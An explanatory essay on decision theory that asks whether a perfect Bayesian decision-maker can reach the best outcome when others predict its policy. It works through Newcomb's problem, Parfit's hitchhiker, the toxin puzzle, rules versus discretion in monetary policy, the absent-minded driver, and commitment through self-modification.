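# Can a perfect decision-maker always reach the best outcome when others can read how it decides?

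## Perfect decision-makers and situations that depend on how they decide

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. The standard ideal is the Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule when it gets new evidence, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, a Cambridge thesis, describes both the rule for choosing and the rule for learning as foundations of the classical theory of agents. A perfect decision-maker is a Bayesian agent that calculates without error and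 always acts on the result, though it can still lack information or have bad luck.

A commuter can reach the station by a road or by a bridge. The road always takes 20 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes when it is open and 40 when it is closed, because the commuter then has to turn back. Before listening to the radio, the commuter puts the chance of a closure at 20 per cent, so the bridge takes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 minutes on average and is the better choice. The radio reports a closure on 90 per cent of the days when the bridge is closed and, by mistake, on 10 per cent of the days when it is open. After hearing such a report, the commuter raises the probability of a closure from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The bridge now takes about 31 minutes on average, so the road is better.

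Taking the road this morning is an act, while a policy is a complete rule for what the agent does (or with what probability) in every situation it could meet, such as "road if the radio reports a closure, bridge otherwise". Without randomising, the commuter has four policies. Always taking the bridge averages 16 minutes, always taking the road 20, following the radio 13.2, and doing the opposite of what the radio suggests 22.8. The commuter would also arrive at the fastest policy by choosing the best act after each possible broadcast. This agreement between best acts and best policy rests on the assumption that the commuter's policy affects neither the bridge nor the radio station.

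### When the world responds only to acts

The commuter's calculation has a general form. Write s for the state of the world, a for the act, P(s) for the agent's probability that the world is in state s, and U(s, a) for the utility of doing a in that state. The agent picks the act that maximises

Σ P(s) × U(s, a), summed over all states s.

The usual model for a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process. Its reward R(s, a) and the probabilities of each next state, T(s, a), depend only on the current state s and the action a, not on the agent's policy. For example, two commuters who turn onto the same closed bridge lose the same half-hour, even if they used different rules to choose that route.

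In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) connect this assumption with the idea that an agent is outside its environment. They give the example of Alexei, who plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen, and never has to think about his own brain. For him, the world is a function f(a), and choosing well means finding the input with the highest output. They find the same separation in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent in an unknown environment. Real agents are part of the world they act on, so others can examine them, and the world can also contain copies of them or reliable predictions of what they will do.

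### When the world responds to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical experiment in which a self-driving car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both. Careful driving does better, because it leads to fewer accidents and only somewhat longer journeys. But once careful cars become common, people learn that these cars rarely take risks, and start cutting in front of them and denying them right of way. Journeys get much longer and part of the safety gain disappears. The experiment correctly measured the value of individual careful acts, but that value is a poor guide to how well a careful policy will do once everyone knows about it.

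To model such cases, Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process. Like a Markov decision process, it has a set of states, a set of acts, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. But T and R also take the policy as an input. If π(a | s) is the probability that policy π takes act a in state s, the reward is R(s, a, π) instead of R(s, a), and the next state is drawn from T(s, a, π). The optimal policy is the π with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, taking into account its effects on T and R as well as on the choice of acts.

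Both functions also give values for acts that π never takes, so we can ask what an agent with a known policy would gain by departing from it once. This question turns out to be central. The model also doesn't require other people to respond sensibly. The mathematics is the same if drivers bully a timid car for no good reason.

A situation that depends on how an agent decides is a policy-dependent environment, and an agent is scrutinised when others can inspect or predict its policy and respond to what they find. At the low end of scrutiny, others guess the policy from the kind of person or machine the agent is, or from its past behaviour. *Rationalists lose when others choose*, a forum post from 2009, describes a possible future with much closer inspection, in which employers could read a candidate's degree of altruism from a brain scan and agents exchange source code. Bell and colleagues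 point out that even with a program's source code, it may be infeasible to work out the exact probabilities of its actions, although anyone who can run the program many times can estimate them. If an agent randomises, others can also know its policy completely without knowing each particular act before it happens.

Observers could go further and reward the reasoning itself. In another forum post, *algorithm dependent problems with self modification*, a mother offers to pay for lunch if her child comes to find eating animals repulsive, and she can tell when the child is lying. A Newcomblike decision process excludes such offers, because two agents with the same policy face the same rewards in it, however they arrived at that policy. This restriction makes the argument harder to dismiss, since nobody would be surprised that a rational agent loses money when somebody pays people to be irrational.

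### Newcomb's problem

The name "Newcomblike" comes from a thought experiment by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the person and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The person knows all of this except the forecast, and nobody can change the contents now.

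| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for people who take one box and for people who take two. One-boxers then expect p × $1,000,000. Two-boxers expect (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, since they get the million only when the predictor is wrong. The two sums are equal when 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, which gives p = 0.5005. One-boxers therefore do better on average even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates that with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. The threshold depends on the ratio between the prizes, and would rise to 0.55 if the large prize were only ten times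 the small one. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6. Neal doubts this, and one-boxers already average $600,000 at that accuracy, compared with $401,000 for two-boxers.

Whether those averages are the right thing to look at is where the two main theories of rational choice part ways. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that rates an act by how good the news of performing it would be. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that rates an act by what it would cause. With s standing for the forecast, the formulas differ in one place:

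EDT: choose the a that maximises Σ P(s | a) × U(s, a)

CDT: choose the a that maximises Σ P(s) × U(s, a)

Under EDT, the agent considers how likely each forecast is given that it takes one box, or given that it takes two. Taking one box is strong evidence of a full box, so the sums above apply and the agent takes one box whenever p exceeds 0.5005. Under CDT, the agent reasons that its choice can't change a forecast already made. If it gives probability c to the million being there, one box is worth c × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth c × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Both boxes are worth $1,000 more for every value of c, so the agent takes both, regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

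The case for CDT is easiest to see in a medical story that Sjölander (2026) uses as a running example in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. A lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In the usual version, smoking itself does no harm, so smokers would have more cancer than non-smokers, but quitting would protect nobody. Someone following CDT similarly thinks that two-boxing is correlated with the empty box but does not cause it.

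Under EDT, a person should take one box only if they believe the predictor's record applies to them, given everything else they know. Neal discusses a contestant whom the predictor has asked only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about what is in the box, so she should take both boxes under EDT, as under CDT. CDT's case for taking both boxes assumes that the choice doesn't influence the prediction. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. The person deciding could not then tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, so they should take one box even under CDT.

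### Accuracy and dependence

A predictor can be accurate without making the environment policy-dependent. Neal describes how a rich, unscrupulous person could build a fairly good predictor today using only statistics on types of people. Suppose four-fifths of the population belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the remaining fifth to a group in which 55 per cent do. The predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one. Its forecasts are then right 77 per cent of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Real data might support nearly this accuracy. In an experiment that the psychologists Shafir and Tversky published in 1992, a simple rule applied afterwards to 40 people's earlier answers would have identified one-boxers and two-boxers with about 70 per cent accuracy, though Neal notes that this figure is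 probably too high because the rule was chosen and tested on the same 40 people.

At 77 per cent, EDT clearly recommends taking one box. But a person who resolved, even years in advance, to become a one-boxer would normally stay in the same statistical group, so the forecast would not change and the new policy would just cost them $1,000.

A predictor may instead read the policy itself. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) models such a predictor with an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability q, the predictor forecasts one box with probability q × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). The forecast is a coin toss at α = 0.5 and matches the policy exactly at α = 1. Switching from never one-boxing to always one-boxing raises the chance of finding the million by 2α − 1 but gives up the $1,000 in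 the other box. With Newcomb's original sums, the switch is worthwhile when (2α − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which requires α above 0.5005. This is the same threshold as before, but the reason is now causal, because changing the policy changes the forecast.

Sjölander generalises this result by asking how a population would fare if a policy-maker could set everyone's decision theory, assuming that people's beliefs about their situation are correct and that the predictor is good enough for EDT to favour one box. Δ is the increase in the chance of a two-box forecast when people follow CDT instead of EDT. Followers of EDT end up richer if Δ is above the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001, and followers of CDT end up richer if it is below. Whether an agent is scrutinised in the sense that matters for the argument therefore depends on Δ, not on the predictor's accuracy.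 Δ may be zero if the predictor relies on age, sex and education, but it may be large if the predictor relies on eye movements, body language or brain activity shaped by the person's way of deciding.

### Two meanings of "best outcome"

Bell and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor reads the agent's policy perfectly. If the policy one-boxes with probability q, the opaque box holds 10 with probability q. The transparent box always holds 5.

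| Policy's probability of one-boxing (q) | Average payoff of taking one box | Average payoff of taking both | Average earned by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. The policy's average payoff, in the last column, is 5 + 5q, so it rises the more often the policy takes one box. These results don't conflict, because each row compares two choices under the same policy, while the last column compares different policies.

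"The best outcome" can mean either the best result that any policy can earn or the best result available once the forecast has been made and the boxes are full or empty. The first is 10, which an agent earns by always taking one box. For that agent the second is 15, which is 5 more than it takes. No policy averages 15, because an agent disposed to take the second box would not have found the first one full. An agent that always takes the best result available at the moment of choice has the policy q = 0, so it is always in the top row and collects 5, which is less than any policy that sometimes takes one box would earn.

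With the original sums and a perfect reading of the agent, an agent who always takes both boxes gets $1,000 and an agent who always takes one gets $1,000,000. Defenders of CDT can accept these figures and still deny that the two-boxer reasons badly. That is a separate dispute, because the question here is whether a perfect decision-maker can always get the best result that any policy can earn.

### The argument that only self-modification helps

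This might suggest that a perfect decision-maker should change itself before anyone looks. The argument for this is best treated as a reconstruction, because its parts come from several authors. *Rationalists lose when others choose* argues that people with power over an agent may prefer one that does not simply maximise its own utility, and that a maximiser finds it harder to hide the better they can see inside it. The idea of acquiring a disposition because others can see it comes from an older discussion in moral philosophy. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) takes up David Gauthier's claim that people are too "translucent" to deceive one another. He grants that it might then be better for someone really to be disposed to carry out threats, and to ignore the threats of others, than merely to appear so. But he denies that this would make it rational to act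 on the disposition when the time came. If Parfit is right, the best policy can require an act that is not the best choice, even for someone who sees the whole situation clearly.

The argument's weak point is its third premise. A commenter under *Rationalists lose when others choose* replied that a rational agent can optimise over strategies instead of single acts, taking into account how others will respond to a known strategy. An agent built that way from the start would seem to have nothing to modify, so the third premise has to be about an agent that chooses act by act. The argument also claims only that self-modification is necessary, and leaves open whether even perfect self-modification would be enough. Perfect self-modification means being able to install any policy in oneself in time and without loss, make it last, and make it visible to anyone who looks.

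1. In some situations the outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as on its acts, because others inspect or predict that policy and respond to it.
2. In such situations stepwise maximisation, which means choosing at each moment the act that is best from there on and taking earlier events as settled, need not follow the optimal policy. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the policy perfectly, it earns $1,000 where the optimal policy earns $1,000,000.
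3. Only self-modification can close this gap. An agent that will maximise stepwise when the moment comes can secure what the optimal policy earns only by first turning itself into an agent that will act differently.
4. A Bayesian agent without that power is therefore limited. However good its probabilities and its arithmetic, there are situations in which it will earn less than another policy would have earned in its place.

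## Why the best choice at each moment can miss the best outcome

Newcomb's problem supports the argument's second premise, that stepwise maximisation need not follow the optimal policy. The case is odd, because a stranger gives away a million dollars and has no apparent reason to care how many boxes anyone takes. The premise would matter less if it held only in such cases, but it also holds for a traveller who needs a lift, for governments that set inflation, and perhaps for a forgetful driver whom nobody is watching.

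### Paying for a rescue afterwards

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops and offers a ride to town for $1,000. The traveller has no cash and could pay only from a cash machine in town. Both care only about themselves, and the driver doesn't want the trouble of suing for the money. So the driver asks whether the traveller will pay, and watches the traveller's face for signs of a lie. The online entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that this driver acts for understandable reasons, unlike the being who fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem.

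Suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, and that the driver reads intentions correctly with probability q, whether or not the traveller would pay. A traveller whose policy is to pay gets the ride with probability q and then gives up $1,000. A traveller whose policy is to refuse gets the ride only when the driver makes a mistake. On average they receive:

Payer: q × $999,000

Refuser: (1 − q) × $1,000,000

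Paying is the better policy when q is above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. If the driver is right nine times in ten, travellers who pay average $899,100 and those who refuse average $100,000. If the driver asked for $500,000, the threshold would rise to two-thirds. As in Newcomb's problem, the comparison assumes that the driver reads the traveller's policy and doesn't judge by something else, such as clothes.

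A traveller who follows CDT and has reached the cash machine decides by what paying would cause. The ride is already over, so paying would only lose them $1,000. Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that such a traveller dies in the desert because they can predict this refusal while still talking to the driver. Saying they will pay would therefore be a lie, and a driver who reliably detects lies would leave them there.

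EDT does no better here, although it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, taking one box is good news about contents the agent hasn't seen, whereas the traveller in town already knows it has been rescued. Once a Bayesian agent updates on the rescue, the probability that it was rescued is 1 whether it pays or refuses. EDT then values paying at $999,000 and refusing at $1,000,000, so the agent refuses. In the desert, the same agent would have welcomed the news that it was going to pay, but a perfect Bayesian agent always updates on the rescue, which removes its reason to pay.

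The utilities in the example already cover everything the traveller cares about, including any wish to act decently. A traveller who minded breaking a promise more than losing $1,000 would pay, and would live. Agents with other goals still face the problem, and they can't solve it by calculating more carefully.

### Payment for an intention

The driver cares about the traveller's intention only because it predicts a payment. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines someone who pays for the intention itself. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you do. If so, the money will be in your bank account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you will be free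 to change your mind.

The best result would be to form the intention, take the money and not drink the toxin. Kavka explains that you can't plan for this, because if at midnight you expect to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink the toxin. At most, you intend to intend to drink it. Simply resolving to drink it is also hard, because you know that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill for a day. The contract also forbids ways of binding yourself, such as hiring a hypnotist or signing away your fortune if you don't drink. You would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars, yet you seem unable to get the money.

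Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act itself, rather than a command you could give yourself at midnight. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. He compares this with belief. People can't believe whatever they would like to, because evidence limits what they can believe, and reasons for acting limit what they can intend in a similar way.

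If intending to drink just means being disposed to drink, the billionaire is paying for a policy, and any agent with that policy would collect the money, however it came to have it. The policy of drinking is then worth a million dollars less a day's illness, while the policy of not drinking is worth nothing. This helps answer the objection that rational agents unsurprisingly lose out because the billionaire seems to pay for a state of mind, like the mother who offers to buy her child lunch. The objection is stronger if people's intentions can differ from what they are disposed to do. Mele (1992) notes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that commentators have mostly discussed which intentions are rational, although the puzzle also raises hard questions about intending itself.

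The puzzle still arises if the scanner makes mistakes. Wapner (2024) discusses a version with a fallible lie detector, and reports estimates that current methods recognise 70 to 80 per cent of true statements and the same share of lies. At 75 per cent accuracy, someone who truly intends to drink would receive $750,000 on average, and someone who falsely claims that intention would receive $250,000. Intending to drink and then drinking would be the better policy for anyone who would rather be ill for a day than lose $500,000.

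Kavka had reached similar conclusions in a 1978 article, "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence". A country may prevent an attack by intending to retaliate, even though retaliating after an attack would do it no good. *Just Imagine* (2023) explains that this intention is conditional, because the country intends to act only if it is attacked. Kavka later used the toxin puzzle to argue that the difficulty also arises for unconditional intentions.

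The difference between choosing the best act and choosing the best policy can be large. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a defender loses 100 if it is attacked and a further 20 if it retaliates. If an opponent attacks with probability 0.05 when it expects retaliation and 0.5 when it expects none, the policy of retaliating loses 0.05 × 120 = 6 on average, while the policy of never retaliating loses 50. But after an attack, the defender's leader must choose between losing 100 and losing 120. A leader who always takes the better option at the time can't sincerely intend to retaliate, and an opponent who understands this has no reason to fear retaliation. The hitchhiker who gets home has to pay every time, whereas a country with a policy of retaliating would rarely have to carry it out. If the threat worked perfectly, the country would never retaliate, yet its safety would still depend on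 being disposed to do so. For Kavka, the problem was also moral, because it might be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do.

### A government that the public understands

People can often predict what a government will do if they know what it wants and how it chooses. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use this to show that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at every date. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better overall if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the government's best choice is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People know that the government will do this, so they build. If the government were sure to leave the houses unprotected, rational people wouldn't build there, and the government would never have to abandon anyone.

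The general argument needs only two periods. Let g₁ and g₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the welfare of society. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends partly on the g₂ that they expect. When the second period arrives, x₁ is in the past, so a government that maximises stepwise chooses the g₂ for which

∂S/∂g₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂g₂ = 0.

For the optimal policy, the sum that has to equal zero includes another term:

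∂x₁/∂g₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁).

This term measures how the second policy affects welfare through the public's earlier decision. Stepwise maximisation omits it, so it gives the optimal policy only if the term is zero. The term is zero if people's earlier decision does not depend on what they expect, or if that decision does not affect welfare.

This is an example of time inconsistency, where a plan is best at the start but the same agent with the same goals prefers to depart from it later. The best-known application is to inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, assume that inflation is harmful but surprise inflation has benefits. For instance, it can reduce unemployment for a while, and it makes the government's debts worth less. US public debt was around $1 trillion in 1981, and they estimate that each 1 per cent of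 surprise inflation would have reduced its real value by about $10 billion.

In their model, π stands for inflation (not for a policy, as it did earlier) and πᵉ for the inflation that the public expects. The government wants to minimise the loss

aπ²/2 − b(π − πᵉ),

where a measures how much inflation hurts and b how much surprises help. With a = 2 and b = 4, the loss is π² − 4(π − πᵉ). A negative loss is a gain.

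If the government can commit to a rule and the public believes it, actual and expected inflation are equal, the second part of the formula disappears, and the loss is π². The best rule is then zero inflation, with a loss of 0. Now suppose the public has already formed its expectation and the government is free to choose. The government treats πᵉ as fixed and sets the derivative with respect to π, 2π − 4, equal to zero, so its best choice is π = 2 whatever the public expects. If people trusted the zero-inflation rule, this choice would give a loss of 4 − 4 × 2 = −4. But people who understand the government's incentives will expect inflation of 2, so there is no surprise and the loss is 4.

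| | Public expects 0 | Public expects 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government chooses 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Government chooses 2 | −4 | 4 |

The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Choosing 2 reduces the loss by 4 in both columns, just as taking the second box always adds $1,000. But a government that reasons this way ends up in the right-hand column, with a loss of 4 instead of the 0 it could have had by keeping to the rule. It would do best by surprising a trusting public, but it can't do this systematically if the public understands how it chooses.

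Kydland and Prescott stress that their result holds even for a government that knows the size and timing of its policies' effects, takes the whole future into account and has one fixed objective. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it holds even when all households are identical, so it doesn't require a conflict between groups with different interests. When the two economists won the Nobel memorial prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) contrasted their work with that of Robert Strotz, who had studied savers whose preferences change over time. Those savers depart from a plan because they want something different, whereas Kydland and Prescott's government departs from its plan while wanting the same thing throughout. Kydland and Prescott also argue that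 the public doesn't have to predict the government perfectly, as long as people know something about how its decisions will respond to events.

Better statistics would not necessarily help either. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that used a tax credit to steady the economy. The government estimated how firms invest, then calculated the best policy assuming they would keep investing the same way. Firms adapted to the new policy, and the government repeated both steps. In one simulation, the first two rounds improved the results, but the process settled on a policy clearly worse than never changing the credit. The difference was roughly equal to missing the targets by 10 per cent on average. In another, the process never settled, and the economy fluctuated more with each round. Whenever the process did settle, the economists found another simple rule that did better.

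One reply is that governments have reputations to protect. In Barro and Gordon's version, if the government inflates more than people expected, the public expects inflation of 2 in the next period and then trusts the government again. By breaking a zero-inflation rule, the government gains 4 now and loses 4 a period later. If later losses count for less than present ones, breaking the rule is still worthwhile, so the public won't believe it. But the public can believe a rule that allows some inflation. Let δ be the present weight of a loss in the next period. If the government breaks a rule that sets inflation at r, it gains (2 − r)² now, and the later loss has a present weight of δ × (4 − r²). The government will therefore keep the rule as long as r is at least 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the lowest believable inflation rate is about 0.11 and the loss is only 0.01. With δ = 0.5, the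 rate is 0.67 and the loss is 0.44.

Reputation can make keeping the rule the best choice at each moment. Stepwise maximisation then comes close to the optimal policy, but only because the government will deal with the same public again, whereas a dying hitchhiker will probably never see the driver again. Even a government would have no reason to protect its reputation in a period that everyone knew was the last. The public would expect it to inflate in that period whatever it had done before, so it would have nothing to lose by inflating in the second-to-last period either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

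A government can also delegate the decision. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, shows that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example above, a banker with a = 8 instead of 2 would choose inflation of 0.5, and the loss by society's own measure would fall from 4 to 0.25. But such a banker lets employment vary too much after large supply shocks, so Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but limited extra weight.

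*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes giving the bank an inflation target below the rate society wants. If high unemployment doesn't persist from one period to the next, the right target removes the excess inflation completely. In the example, a banker whose target was −2, but who still valued surprises as society does, would choose 0. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, central bank reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on this line of research, and empirical studies support the idea that such reforms can lower inflation without raising average unemployment. The banker in these schemes still makes the best choice at each moment, but by a different standard from society's, and that difference is why society gets a better result.

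### A driver who forgets

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the problem of the absent-minded driver, in which no one predicts anything. Someone in a bar is planning the drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Passing both means a night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and on reaching one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed another. As the forum entry *Absent-Minded Driver* notes, only the driver's poor memory links the two decisions.

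A plan can't tell the driver to do different things at the two exits. Always leaving the motorway gives 0, and always continuing gives 1. But the driver can also randomise. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now the driver reaches an exit. Drivers who follow this plan see the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of the exits they see are first exits. If the driver therefore gives probability 0.6 to being at the first, and considers switching to a new p from here on, the expected result is

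0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

The best p is now 1/3, which appears to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. Yet a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at every exit would average only 1. The driver's goals haven't changed, and the driver has learned nothing new, since seeing an exit was certain from the start. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two plausible principles conflict: keeping to a good plan unless there is new information or a change of goals, and maximising expected utility at each point, given the driver's beliefs.

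Switching to 1/3 doesn't settle the matter, because it also changes how likely the driver is to be at the first exit. Only one policy remains the best choice when the driver reconsiders in this way. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* shows that this policy is to continue with probability 4/9, which has a value of about 1.19, still less than 4/3. This reasoning is stepwise maximisation in the strict sense. It accounts for how a new p would affect the present exit and any later one, but treats the probability of having already passed an exit as fixed.

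Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and must take the choice at the other exit as given. Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing gives 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6. The driver has no reason to prefer either, and so can randomise as planned. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, they say that, in general, the decision that is best when planning is also best when the time comes to act.

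Piccione and Rubinstein respond to this and other criticisms in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to treat a change of mind as a single event, when the circumstances at the other exit are identical. They also see no reason to assume that the driver can randomise. This second point seems important, because the calculation of Aumann and colleagues fails if the driver cannot randomise. Neither choice then remains best once the driver expects to make it. The best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1. But a driver following it thinks each exit is equally likely, so leaving now appears to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, even if the choice at the other exit stays the same. A driver who expects always to leave must be at the first exit, and should therefore continue.

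Even with randomisation, choosing the best act at each exit doesn't always lead to the best plan. Suppose leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and continuing to the motel is worth 2. The best plan is always to continue. But a driver who expects to leave at every exit knows that this must be the first one, and that continuing would mean leaving at the second and getting 0 instead of 1. The driver therefore leaves, and has no reason to change the habit. Aumann and colleagues accept that their approach may not lead to the best plan, and say that the driver can coordinate the two choices only before setting out.

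### Which theories fail in which cases

In all these cases, the agent's policy affects something that the agent treats as fixed when it chooses. This may be a driver's judgement, the result of a brain scan, the public's expectations or the agent's own behaviour at another exit. The agent correctly works out which act is best from then on, but its calculation leaves out part of the policy's value.

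| Case | Agent following CDT | Agent following EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes and usually finds one empty | Takes one box and usually gets the million |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuses to pay, so a reliable driver leaves it behind | Also refuses, because it already knows of the rescue |
| Toxin and deterrence | Foresees that it won't act, so can't form the intention | The same |
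| Inflation | Chooses 2 | Chooses 0 if it doesn't know what the public expects, 2 if it does |
| Absent-minded driver, able to randomise | Can keep to the best plan | Depends on how it assigns probabilities |
| Absent-minded driver, unable to randomise | Has no stable choice | Continues, which is the best plan |

EDT helps in some of these cases because the agent can treat its choice as evidence of something it hasn't yet observed. A government that didn't know what the public expected, but was sure the public had predicted it correctly, would treat choosing 2 as evidence that people expected 2, so it would choose 0. If it had already read a reliable survey of expectations, its choice would give it no further evidence, and it would choose 2. The same government therefore does better under EDT when it knows less. Similarly, in Kavka's toxin puzzle, you learn in the morning whether you have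 been paid, and from then on drinking can't be evidence of anything you care about.

The results for the absent-minded driver are less clear. *Lost memories and useless coins* finds that the solution depends both on whether the driver follows CDT or EDT and on how the driver assigns probabilities on reaching an exit. Under EDT, the driver treats the choice of p as news about both exits. Counting every exit seen equally, the driver gives probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first exit, and the expected result is

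(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

This is highest when p is about 0.53, which earns an average of about 1.28 per trip, slightly less than the best plan. If seeing an exit instead leaves the probabilities of the three destinations unchanged, the calculation is the same as in the bar, and the best p is again 2/3.

The second premise therefore doesn't need the driver's case, because the hitchhiker and the inflation model already support it, and the agents in both remember everything and make no mistakes. An agent that kept to the plan that looked best at the start, as defenders of resolute and updateless choice recommend, would pay for the ride and hold inflation at zero. According to the third premise, a Bayesian agent can't decide this way without first changing itself.

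## What perfect self-modification must be able to do

Changing oneself to act differently later is an extreme form of commitment. People can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of their own freedom. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so a refusal to pay more than $16,000 isn't believable. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third person, and will forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so refusing it is the buyer's best choice. A seller who sees the bet must accept $16,000 or keep the house.

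Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, applied a similar idea to people who can't trust their own future behaviour. The article opens with Odysseus ordering his crew to tie him up, and to add more ropes if he begs for release. People who tend to abandon their plans can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for their later selves. Otherwise, they have to choose among the plans they will carry out, so their future disobedience limits them as a budget does. A stepwise maximiser's goals never change, but its choice of plans is limited in the same way. For example, a hitchhiker who will refuse to pay in town can't choose the plan of paying.

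Binding takes the decision away from the later self, whereas a bet or a penalty only changes what that self stands to lose. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a bound agent as an automaton that carries out its earlier plan without considering its current information and goals. Someone who had bound themselves to take one box would take it without deciding to. Schwarz therefore thinks that a rational agent could end up one-boxing, even though no agent could rationally decide to at the time. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that ideally rational agents need the capacity to bind themselves. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines that people in a world full of biscuits might evolve this capacity, because it would let them make resolutions about their diet that they could never reconsider.

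### Six conditions and a proof

Perfect self-modification is binding without any practical limits. It guarantees the best result that any policy can earn if six conditions hold:

1. The agent can install any policy.
2. It installs the policy before anyone looks.
3. The policy lasts, whatever the agent might later prefer.
4. Anyone who looks sees the policy that the agent really has.
5. The change is free.
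6. Others react to the resulting policy, and not to the act of changing or to the thoughts and values behind the policy.

Let V(π) be the expected utility of having policy π, counting everyone's response to it. Suppose the agent installs π. Because the policy lasts, all the agent's later acts follow it. Because the change comes first and is visible, everyone who responds to the agent responds to π. The change costs nothing and nobody reacts to it as such, so it makes no other difference. Therefore

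expected utility of installing π = V(π).

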